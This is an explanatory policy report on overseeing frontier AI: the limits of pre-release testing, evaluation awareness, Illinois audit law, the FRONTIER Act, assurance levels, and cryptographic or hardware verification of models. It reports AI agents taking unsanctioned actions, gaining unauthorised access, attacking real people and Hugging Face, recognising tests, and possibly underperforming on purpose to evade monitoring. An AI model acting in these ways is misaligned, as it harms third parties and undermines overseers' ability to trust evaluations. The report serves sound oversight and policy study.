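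No American reporting law would have required this disclosure. The California and New York laws require only developers to report incidents, so a tester that causes one doesn't have to report it. Anthropic probably didn't have to report this incident either, because nobody was hurt. As governments test more models, lawmakers could close this gap by applying the same reporting deadlines to anyone who runs a frontier model without its safeguards.

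### What 1,000 clean trials can prove

If a government gives a new model 1,000 tasks and the model does nothing dangerous in any of them, the testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. As with the sample of 300 agent runs, this is because a model that failed 0.3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰) of passing every task.

That is a weak guarantee for a product with many users. A failure rate of 0.3% would produce 30,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the limit to 30 failures, the testers would need about a million trials without a failure. If each trial took five hours, roughly as long as GPT-6.2 Astra needed for Zero Energy, they would have to run almost 7,000 at once to finish within the 30 days that the American order mentions.

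Anthropic's own records show how rare a serious failure can be. The company reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, as The Indian Express reported in August. At that rate, a test of 1,000 runs would find nothing about 98% of the time. (Anthropic blamed misconfigured test environments, so the rate would probably be much higher in runs where the model had a way out, and close to zero in the rest.)

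Small tests can also mislead people who compare models. In AISI's July test, nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 included unsanctioned actions. The five other models took no unsanctioned actions, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. Nine clean runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, so the test provides little evidence that those models were safer than Mythos 5.

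The calculation also assumes that trials are independent and resemble real use. In July, agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left, so one failure made others more likely. Real use is more varied than any test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn much from these results beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that results become less reliable as testers move from a single model to a system of several agents, because more things can vary.

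Testing before release is good at finding common failures before they affect anyone, but it cannot replace incident reports, because rare failures may appear only after millions of uses. Test results can also help regulators check those reports. If a test finds that a model exceeds its permissions in 1% of runs, and the developer then reports no incidents in a million similar runs, a regulator should ask whether the developer is looking for them. Reports of unexpected failures, in turn, give testers new scenarios to try on the next model.

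### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently as a result. In 96% of runs during AISI's pre-release testing, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's account of AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

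A model can notice that it is being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic looked for a link between the two using tools that interpret a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit of Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness were connected to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how those choices changed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the audit made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

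In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). One might expect the opposite, since a model that recognises a safety test could behave better during it.

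The explanation seems to be what the models thought the test was for. When a model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, it succeeded 61% of the time. When it guessed that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, it succeeded only 23% of the time, presumably because it took the warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this experimentally. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose substantially raised its score, and telling it the wrong one substantially lowered it.

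A regulator cannot correct a test score by subtracting a fixed number of points for test awareness, because the error can go in either direction and depends on what the model infers. Still, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* points out that models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so scores may be more reliable for ranking models than for predicting how often one will fail. The study covered only six models, all from one company, and matched test cases to real ones only approximately.

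Testing before release also does not settle whether a model might be underperforming on purpose, which is the most worrying possibility. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic, in its 2026 risk report, warned that a model could do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Redwood Research argues that if models often know about an audit and can hide their intentions from it, auditors should not expect to catch a model that consistently tries to deceive them. A clean result would then be weak evidence of safety. Redwood suggests measuring how well models evade detection and using that to decide how far to trust an audit.

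A bad test result is harder to dismiss than a good one. After Mythos 5 attacked real people in AISI's July test, AISI recreated the test to find out why. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, even if the model claimed to believe that nothing was real. That seems right for regulators too, because the model's beliefs made no difference to the danger the software maintainer faced in July.

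Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, but OpenAI warns that a setting that seemed real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Comparing test results with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, may work better. OpenAI could do this because it has the records. A government that sees the model only before release would have to demand them from the developer afterwards. The EU's powers could support such a demand, but Britain's agreements may not.

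### The security cost of government access

Each government that receives a frontier model adds another place from which it could be stolen. Testers most need the version without safeguards, which is also the version criminals and hostile states would most like to have. Governments are not obviously safer than companies. The Straits Times reports that AI-assisted cyberattacks have recently targeted the Canadian government, a British government department and the European Commission, which is one of the bodies that can demand access to a model.

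Governments have their own reasons to want a model that is good at hacking, so a developer may worry that intelligence agencies will use its model for attacks instead of testing it. The UK government says AISI works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. Working with them brings valuable expertise, but it means a developer needs clear limits on who may use its model and for what.

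The security risk of a test depends on how much access testers get. If they query the model on the developer's servers, a breach of the government's systems cannot expose the weights, although an attacker with stolen login details could still use the version without safeguards. Giving the government the weights creates a far greater risk, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Secure hardware might eventually let a government test a model without being able to copy it.

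AISI's incident involved a different danger, since nobody stole a model and no agent tried to break into the institute's internal systems. AISI paused its highest-risk tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reviewed its test designs, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had resumed most testing by 1 October. The pause shows a drawback of depending on one public tester, because companies kept developing models while its riskiest tests were suspended.

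Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that a capable model with bad aims can already cause harm during training or a company's own tests, so release is no longer the most important barrier. The attack on Hugging Face supports his argument, because most of the agents in it ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A test in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the attack, and would never happen for a model that stays inside the company. But testing throughout training would require governments to have access for months instead of weeks, to models whose capabilities are not yet known even to their developers.

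## Independent audits required by law in Illinois

A government test can show what a model is able to do, but an audit is needed to check whether the developer followed its own safety rules when it decided to release the model. In an audit, an independent party uses non-public information to examine a developer's claims and practices against a standard. Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, in early July 2026.

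The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Until then, the best evidence about how the audits might work comes from the text of the act, voluntary reviews such as METR's, and audits in other industries.

### What the auditor examines

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies much of California's SB 53. It has almost the same definition of a critical safety incident and the same compute and revenue thresholds, so it also misses capable models trained with less compute. Like New York, Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to register.

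From 1 January 2028, every large frontier developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the act. A company that becomes a large developer later has 90 days before the duty begins. Section 10 contains most of the reporting duties that Illinois shares with California: the safety framework, the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use, and the ban on misleading statements. The auditor can compare what the company wrote with the underlying records. SB 53 gives no California official that power.

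The audit does not cover incident reports, which come under Section 15. The auditor can still examine them indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If a developer committed in its framework to scanning every agent's transcript within a week, the auditor could ask for the scanning records. If the developer committed only to "appropriate monitoring", it might pass without ever searching its transcripts.

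The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act doesn't mention interviews with staff or direct use of the models. An auditor could argue that it needs both, but a developer that wanted a narrow audit could reply that neither counts as "materials".

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report names everyone who worked on the audit, discloses their conflicts of interest, and describes the methods and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

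### Checking one claim

Suppose a developer's published framework contains this commitment: "Before we release a frontier model, we switch off its safeguards and test whether it could help a non-expert make a biological weapon. Our head of safety must approve the release." An auditor would have to check several things to confirm that the developer kept it.

| Part of the claim | Evidence the auditor would need | What the evidence might reveal |
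|---|---|---|
| The test came before the release | Dated test logs and the release record | Customers had the model before the test was finished |
| The developer tested the model it released | Hashes of the tested and released versions | Further training changed the model after the test |
| The safeguards were off | The settings used in the test, and a rerun of some questions | The developer counted refusals as inability |
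| The results support the published summary | All results, including abandoned tests | The developer published only the favourable ones |
| The head of safety approved the release | The signed decision, meeting notes and an interview | Approval came afterwards, or under pressure |
| Every new model went through this process | A list of releases from product or billing records | Some versions skipped it |

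The last part is the easiest to miss, because a developer may release many versions of a model and show the auditor the best-documented one. Suppose it released 40 versions in a year, four of them without the test. An auditor who examined 10 at random would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. Checking the dates and approvals for all 40 would be more reliable and fairly quick, so the auditor could do that and limit the expensive reruns to a sample.

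### Who sees the report

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which also receives the incident reports. These officials can ask to see the report, but the act gives them access only to a redacted version, so the officials who enforce the law may learn no more than the public.

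The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, among other reasons. The redactions could be extensive, as they were in METR's November study of Anthropic. The developer must describe and justify them as far as it can without revealing the redacted information. It must also keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years, so the Attorney General could try to obtain it in a lawsuit.

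Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer violates the act if it fails to commission an audit or breaches its own framework, so an auditor who describes a breach gives the state evidence for a case. But the act does not require the developer to carry out the auditor's recommendations.

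### Standards in California and a study in Virginia

Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet agreed on detailed standards for frontier AI. California's SB 813 starts with this problem by asking a state agency to convene working groups that will set standards and procedures for independent verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit.

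Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license these organisations and to recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California measures, expects Virginia's legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. Illinois is the only state for which the coalition's summary describes a duty on developers to commission annual audits.

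The Illinois and California laws could complement each other. OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered in San Francisco, so an auditor working there on an Illinois audit would probably need to be on California's register. California could end up deciding who is qualified to do the audits Illinois requires.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would apply much of Illinois's audit requirement to large developers. It would also require continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years.

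| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act: large developers | FRONTIER Act: very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the company meet its duties and follow its framework? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the framework and safeguards good enough? |
| Examiner | A competent third party; no licence | A competent third party; no licence | An organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
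| Access | Materials | Materials, records, staff and systems | Materials, records, staff and systems |
| Frequency | Every year | Every year | At least every six months, and within seven days if an earlier finding no longer holds |
| What the government sees | A redacted report | A redacted report, though another clause would send unredacted copies of published documents to the Commerce Department | The report when the company gets it, and the unredacted evidence on request |

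The verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, which no test can settle. The bill gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, because they could lose their licence if a model they approved turned out to be too dangerous. They could keep it if they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. The bill also means that theft of model weights or loss of control no longer has to cause death or injury to count as a critical safety incident. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could then be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

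The Foundation for American Innovation calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, backed the bill's requirement for independent assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but the company has not endorsed the whole bill.

Anthropic had been circulating in Congress a different bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web reported that under this draft, evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Without licences, more organisations could start work quickly, but the government would have no simple way to remove a bad evaluator. Anthropic promised to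 rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In mid-September it was still waiting for a committee hearing. Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and said the House could combine the bill with related ones for a vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The office of its co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, said it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If Congress passed it in 2027, a federal audit might replace the Illinois audit before the first Illinois audit took place.

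### Four levels of assurance

None of these laws gives readers a simple way to tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit supports. Some contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the field growing.

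| Level | Duration | Access | What readers still have to trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with some safeguards off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says | Possible already |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months | Deeper access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; decision records; interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deliberately deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
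| AAL-3: high | Several years | The inner workings of all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with large investments |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has invented a completely new way to evade the checks | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with large investments |

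In the biological weapons example, an AAL-1 auditor could read the test report and run some tests of its own. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat part of the company's test and confirm from internal records that the head of safety approved the release in time. An AAL-3 auditor would follow the decision as it happened. At AAL-4, the evidence would have to convince someone who assumed the company was trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 might be necessary for an agreement between the United States and China.

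They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits. METR's 11-week study at the company in 2026 came closer to AAL-2, but it measured the pace of research rather than compliance.

An Illinois audit could fall at either of these levels. An auditor who read only documents would probably reach AAL-1, while a serious assessment of internal controls would need the interviews and decision records of AAL-2. Two companies could therefore comply with the same law and publish reports that deserve very different amounts of trust. The state could easily fix this by requiring auditors to state the level on the first page.

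### Why the top two levels were not ready

The biggest obstacle to AAL-3 and AAL-4 is proving that the company has left out nothing important. An auditor can confirm that a document is accurate much more easily than it can rule out that another exists. An employee can also switch off a safeguard in seconds or carry a model's weights out on a USB stick.

Accounting for all of a company's computing would help auditors find a secret model, because training one requires chips. However, if a developer's chips performed 10²⁷ operations in a year and the auditor could explain 95% of them, the remaining 5 × 10²⁵ would be enough for a training run five times the EU's threshold. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying employees who reveal undeclared computing, since one honest witness may be more useful than a large set of records.

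Secrecy is another problem, because the evidence that would convince a sceptical outsider is often what a company most needs to protect. Countries faced the same problem when they negotiated arms control treaties. A company could vet auditors thoroughly and divide sensitive material among them. Cryptography might eventually let the company prove a fact without revealing the data behind it, but such methods were still too slow for frontier models.

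The higher levels also require monitoring that detects when a change invalidates an earlier finding. Companies had little suitable software for this in January 2026. A simpler option is to have auditors work inside the company permanently, as US inspectors do at the largest financial institutions. AI companies could try this without new technology.

### Letting auditors read secrets

At AAL-2 and above, auditors may need computing records, internal risk assessments, incident reports, meeting notes and versions of a model without safeguards. Companies in other industries already share material this sensitive. Before a merger, for example, they often use a "clean team", whose members can read the other company's confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict of interest.

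Illinois lets developers make auditors read material on the premises without copying it or taking notes. This protects secrets but can weaken the audit. An auditor who remembers a damaging email but has no copy will struggle to defend a finding that the company disputes, and nobody else can check the work. A better arrangement would let auditors take notes that stay in a sealed archive at the company, with a hash stored outside the company to reveal any changes. The FRONTIER Act would require very large developers and their verifiers to keep the supporting evidence for at least five years.

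Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company's board, and sometimes regulators, should get the full audit report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. In Illinois, the developer is responsible for the summary, and the auditor does not have to approve it. Brundage and colleagues also say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as established practice in other kinds of audit allows. Otherwise, companies could easily avoid a bad finding by refusing access.

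### Auditors who depend on their clients

Under the Illinois act, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. But an auditor who hopes to be hired again the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron and collapsed after Enron's fraud came to light. The Transparency Coalition treats this as evidence that auditors have a reputation to protect. It is at least as good evidence that protecting a reputation isn't enough of a motive to prevent bad audits, because the firm approved the accounts anyway. Brundage and colleagues blame failures like this on auditors' dependence on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

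Financial auditors treat getting 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees from one client as a warning sign of dependence. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same would need at least seven to stay below 15%. There may not be seven suitable frontier developers, in which case the auditor would also have to do other work. But consulting for the same developers would create another conflict of interest.

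Illinois could require a waiting period before staff move between an auditor and its client, and ban auditors from selling the client other services. A stronger remedy would have developers pay into a common fund and let a public body assign the auditors. Brundage and colleagues want companies to stop paying their auditors directly before the industry grows much larger, but they do not settle on a replacement. The Illinois act already requires the lead auditor to sign the findings, and some research on financial audits has found that results improve when auditors have to do this.

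### A shortage of auditors

Frontier AI audits need people who understand model testing, computer security, company management and sometimes biology. Many of the best-qualified people have worked for an AI company and still own shares in it. Brundage and colleagues would not let shareholders lead an audit of a company whose shares they own, but would let them do narrow technical tasks if they disclosed the shares. They also suggest training academic researchers and forming teams that combine large accounting firms with AI specialists and security testers.

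Illinois's audit requirement starts on a fixed date, no matter how few auditors are available. The more cautious FRONTIER Act would delay its requirement for very large developers until at least a year after the government had licensed a verifier with capacity to take a client, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether there were enough verifiers. Illinois's approach puts more pressure on the auditing market to grow, but also on companies to hire whoever is available.

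Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage worse, because a small auditor might refuse to examine a dangerous model if a mistake could bankrupt it. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from claims over a catastrophe, except those for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. That might attract more verifiers, but the main penalty for careless work would then be the loss of a licence. The Act apparently would not stop a developer from suing a verifier over sales lost because of a critical report.

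### Box-ticking and outdated findings

An Illinois auditor has to check whether the company kept its promises, not whether the promises were good. The auditor could therefore confirm every part of the biological weapons claim even if the test was too easy to detect a dangerous model. For very large developers, the FRONTIER Act would add a check of whether the promises were good, but that may be hard to determine. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected to an earlier federal blueprint from OpenAI because the blueprint's audits relied on methods that did not yet exist.

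Practices in other fields suggest some partial remedies for box-ticking. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their computer systems, and good testers look for weaknesses that no checklist mentions. AI auditors could have the same freedom to choose their methods. In the United States, a public oversight board inspects the work of companies' financial auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI that could repeat a sample of audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body would reduce box-ticking but not eliminate it, since financial auditors sometimes follow procedures and miss larger problems despite their oversight board.

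Annual audits also go out of date quickly because developers change their models and safeguards between audits. Findings about how a company makes decisions should last longer, so a yearly audit suits those better. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, such as a particular model version and set of safeguards. A major change would trigger a new review, and automatic monitoring would cover the fastest-changing parts. Similarly, an aviation organisation must seek an amended approval when changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

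### What an audit costs

Brundage and colleagues give very rough estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. The smallest company that Illinois requires to hire an auditor has revenue of about $500 million a year, so a $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost it roughly 0.2% of its annual revenue. These estimates may leave out much of the time the company's own engineers spend answering questions, but price alone is a weak argument against auditing companies this large.

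A more serious problem is that the maximum penalty for a first violation is also $1 million. A company that refused an AAL-2 audit might pay no more than one that accepted it, at least in the first year. The $3 million maximum for later violations makes repeated refusal less attractive, and customers or insurers might avoid a company without an audit report. The FRONTIER Act would deter refusal far more strongly, because its $1 million penalty could apply for each day a violation continued.

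### What internal auditors can add

Some companies also have internal auditors, employees who check the work of other departments and have some independence from the product teams. They can work all year, read confidential records without special arrangements, and notice within days that a team has skipped a test. An outside auditor who comes once a year could use their findings to decide where to look for problems, and repeat a few of their checks to see how far to trust the rest.

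Internal auditors could also follow up warnings from staff. The Illinois act requires large developers to give employees who work on the most serious risks an anonymous way to report dangers or violations. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share the reports at least quarterly with its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing.

Internal auditors still work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues do not consider them independent enough to assure outsiders on their own. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised the regulator for relying so heavily on the company to certify its own aircraft. An Illinois auditor should therefore ask whom the internal auditors report to, whether managers can stop an inquiry, and what happened the last time the internal auditors objected to a release.

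## Checking AI computations without revealing the model or the data

An auditor in Illinois could compare the hash of the model a developer tested with the hash of the model it released. But a hash only identifies a set of weights, and doesn't show which weights produced a particular customer's answer. Suppose a developer tests a model in June and reports the results, then states in September that customers are still using the same model. By then the developer may have compressed the model to save money, or trained it further, without anyone outside the company noticing. The regulator wants to check the September statement, but the developer will not hand over the weights.

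The developer could run the model on hardware that produces signed evidence of what it is running, attach a mathematical proof to the model's answers, or let a trusted party rerun some of the computations. In each case, the regulator needs a fingerprint of the tested model, recorded in June, to compare with the later evidence.

### Running the model in a trusted execution environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated part of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that identifies the program it is running. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain how this works. For the September check, the steps would be:

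1. **Loading.** The processor starts the TEE and creates a temporary key, which it uses to encrypt everything the TEE holds in memory. A technician who copied the memory would get only encrypted data.
2. **Measurement.** Each layer of software hashes the next one before starting it, from the firmware up to the program that runs the model. That program receives the weights in encrypted form, decrypts them inside the TEE and hashes them too.
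3. **Attestation.** The regulator sends a random number. The processor puts this number, the hashes and a newly created public key into a report. It signs the report with a private key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
4. **Comparison.** The regulator uses the manufacturer's certificates to check that the signature came from a genuine chip. It then looks for its random number and compares the hashes with the ones it expects.

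The random number stops the developer from reusing an old report. The public key stops it from showing a genuine report and then answering from a different machine, because only the TEE that produced the report can read messages encrypted with that key.

The regulator can interpret the software hashes only if it knows which program they belong to. The developer can publish the program's source code so that anyone can rebuild the program and get the same hash. The weights can stay secret, because the regulator needs only their hash from June.

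*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that connects a test to later use of the model. A TEE runs the test, signs a statement containing the result and the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log. When the developer later loads a model to serve customers, another TEE compares the model's hash with the one in the log and stops if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links it to the tested model.

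Unless each answer is attested, a developer could keep the tested model on one machine for inspections and send everyone else's questions to a cheaper model. A regulator could pose as an ordinary customer and check the attestations it receives.

### Whom the regulator still has to trust

The regulator has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which certifies the signing keys and writes firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. If the keys leaked, someone could forge attestations. Trask and colleagues argue that the manufacturer and the company running the computers would have to collude to defeat the protection, and that users may reasonably consider this unlikely.

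The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, concludes that the technology cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who carries out targeted attacks. Manufacturers explicitly say that their products are not designed to resist physical attacks. *TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that such attacks are practical on some chips, where someone with access to the machine can extract the signing key and forge attestations.

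ANSSI wrote mainly for customers who worry about their cloud company. The regulator in the example is in a weaker position if the developer owns the data centre, because the developer then physically controls the hardware used to check its own claim. ANSSI advises customers who fear a targeted attack to choose a cloud company they trust or use their own protected hardware. Similarly, the regulator could require the developer to run attested models in a building that an independent company controls.

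Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating a test on TEEs from several manufacturers. Anyone faking the result would then have to deceive verifiers who might each rely on a different manufacturer. But every additional TEE would also receive the weights and the questions, and a single broken one could leak them.

### Proving an answer with cryptography

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it did a computation correctly without revealing the secret inputs. The developer is the prover and the regulator is the verifier. The proof depends on mathematics, so a corrupt chip manufacturer could not forge it.

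*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes the main components. In June, the developer makes a commitment to the weights, a short fingerprint that prevents the developer from changing them later. Unlike an ordinary hash, a commitment also lets the developer prove facts about the weights while keeping them hidden. The developer would have to prove that some of its June test answers came from the committed weights, or the regulator could not be sure that the commitment belonged to the tested model.

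In September, the developer expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations. It then produces a proof that the weights it committed to in June give a particular answer to a particular question. The regulator checks the proof against the question, the answer and the June commitment, without seeing the weights.

A short proof can cover billions of operations because the verifier checks them at random points. Much of a language model's computation is adding up long lists of products, and a technique called sumcheck can prove that such a total is correct.

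Suppose the developer has committed to the numbers 3, 5, 2 and 7, which add up to 17, but claims a total of 18. It must first state the sum of each half of the list. The true sums are 8 and 9, so to reach 18 it must misstate at least one, perhaps by giving 8 and 10. The true sums define the line 8 + *x*, which equals 8 when *x* is 0 and 9 when *x* is 1. The false sums define the line 8 + 2*x*. These lines meet only at *x* = 0.

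The verifier picks a random *x*, such as 5, and asks the developer to justify the value of its line there. The false line gives 18, but the two new numbers computed from the original four add up to 13. The developer now has to defend a false claim about two numbers instead of four. Each round halves the list, so a list of about a million numbers takes 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier checks a single value against the commitment. In practice, the verifier chooses *x* from an enormous range, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass by chance. A zero-knowledge version also masks the intermediate figures so they do not reveal the weights.

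Checking a proof usually takes seconds or less, but producing one is expensive. Xia and colleagues collected these costs from developers of proof systems, who used different hardware and security settings:

| Model | What the developer proves | Reported speed or time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Generated text | Up to 174 tokens a minute | Server without a GPU |
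| Gemma 3, 270 million | Generated text | Up to 86 tokens a minute | Server without a GPU |
| A 13-billion-parameter model | One pass through 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Models of 3 to 13 billion parameters | One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 122 to 249 seconds | One A100 GPU |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | Generated text | 53 tokens a second, according to the vendor | One H100 GPU |

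The fine-tuning proofs took about 1,000 times as long as the fine-tuning itself. One reason is that AI chips are built for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, while many proof systems use numbers of about 256 bits. The developer also has to account for every intermediate result. Doing this for one fine-tuning step on a 7-billion-parameter model took 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the software processed the layers one at a time.

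These proofs require too much computation to cover every answer from most large models, but occasional checks are feasible. If the regulator asked for proofs of 300 answers and each took 803 seconds, one chip could produce them all in under three days. For a model with a trillion parameters, a single proof would take about 17 hours if the time grew in proportion to size, and would need far more memory than one chip has.

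The systems that Xia and colleagues measured begin by converting the model to whole-number or fixed-point arithmetic, which slightly changes its calculations. The proof therefore applies to the converted model. To answer the regulator's question, the developer would have to test that version in June and serve the same one to customers in September.

### Repeating a random sample

The regulator could also have a trusted operator repeat part of the developer's work. The developer would record every question, answer and setting in a tamper-evident log. The regulator would then choose 300 answers at random, and the operator would run the questions that produced them through the tested model again.

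If the regulator checked 300 answers, it would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false answer if the developer had falsified 1% of them, as with the sample of 300 agent runs. A developer that used a cheaper model to save money would probably use it for far more than 1% of answers. If it used the cheaper model for a fifth of them, 14 checks would give the regulator the same chance. But if the developer had falsified only one answer in a million, the regulator would almost certainly miss it with 300 checks.

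The regulator in the example cannot be the operator, because the operator needs the weights. An independent laboratory could work on the developer's premises, or the developer could load the tested model into a TEE. Xia and colleagues also mention systems in which several companies run the same computation and a referee settles any disagreement. These work if at least one of the companies is honest, but each company would need the model.

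Even an honest rerun may give a different answer, because computers round numbers as they calculate and the order of the calculation can affect the result. Suppose a machine keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, it rounds 1,000.4 down to 1,000 twice and finishes with 1,000. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 1,000.8 up to 1,001.

Different chips may add the same numbers in a different order, and a single chip may change the order when it handles more customers at once. This creates tiny rounding differences. When two words are almost equally likely to come next, a rounding difference can change which word the model picks, and everything after it may differ as well.

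This greatly weakens a sample of 300. Suppose 2% of honest answers fail to match when the operator repeats them. The regulator should then expect about six mismatches from an honest developer and nine from one that falsified 1% of its answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The regulator would need to check roughly 2,700 answers to tell the two apart with about 95% confidence either way.

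The operator can reduce the mismatches by using the same type of chip, software and settings, or software that always calculates in the same order. It can also check the answer one token at a time, by giving the model the recorded text up to each point and testing whether the model could plausibly have chosen the next recorded token. An early rounding difference then doesn't make the rest of the answer look false. However, the regulator has to decide how much deviation to allow, and a generous allowance could hide the use of a lightly compressed model.

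### How the methods compare

| | Trusted execution environment | Zero-knowledge proof | Repeating a sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Often a few per cent more computing time | Very high for the developer, low for the regulator | The cost of repeating hundreds or thousands of answers |
| Secrecy | Hides the weights unless someone breaks into the TEE | Hides the weights even from the verifier | The operator has the weights and sees customers' questions, unless the rerun takes place in a TEE |
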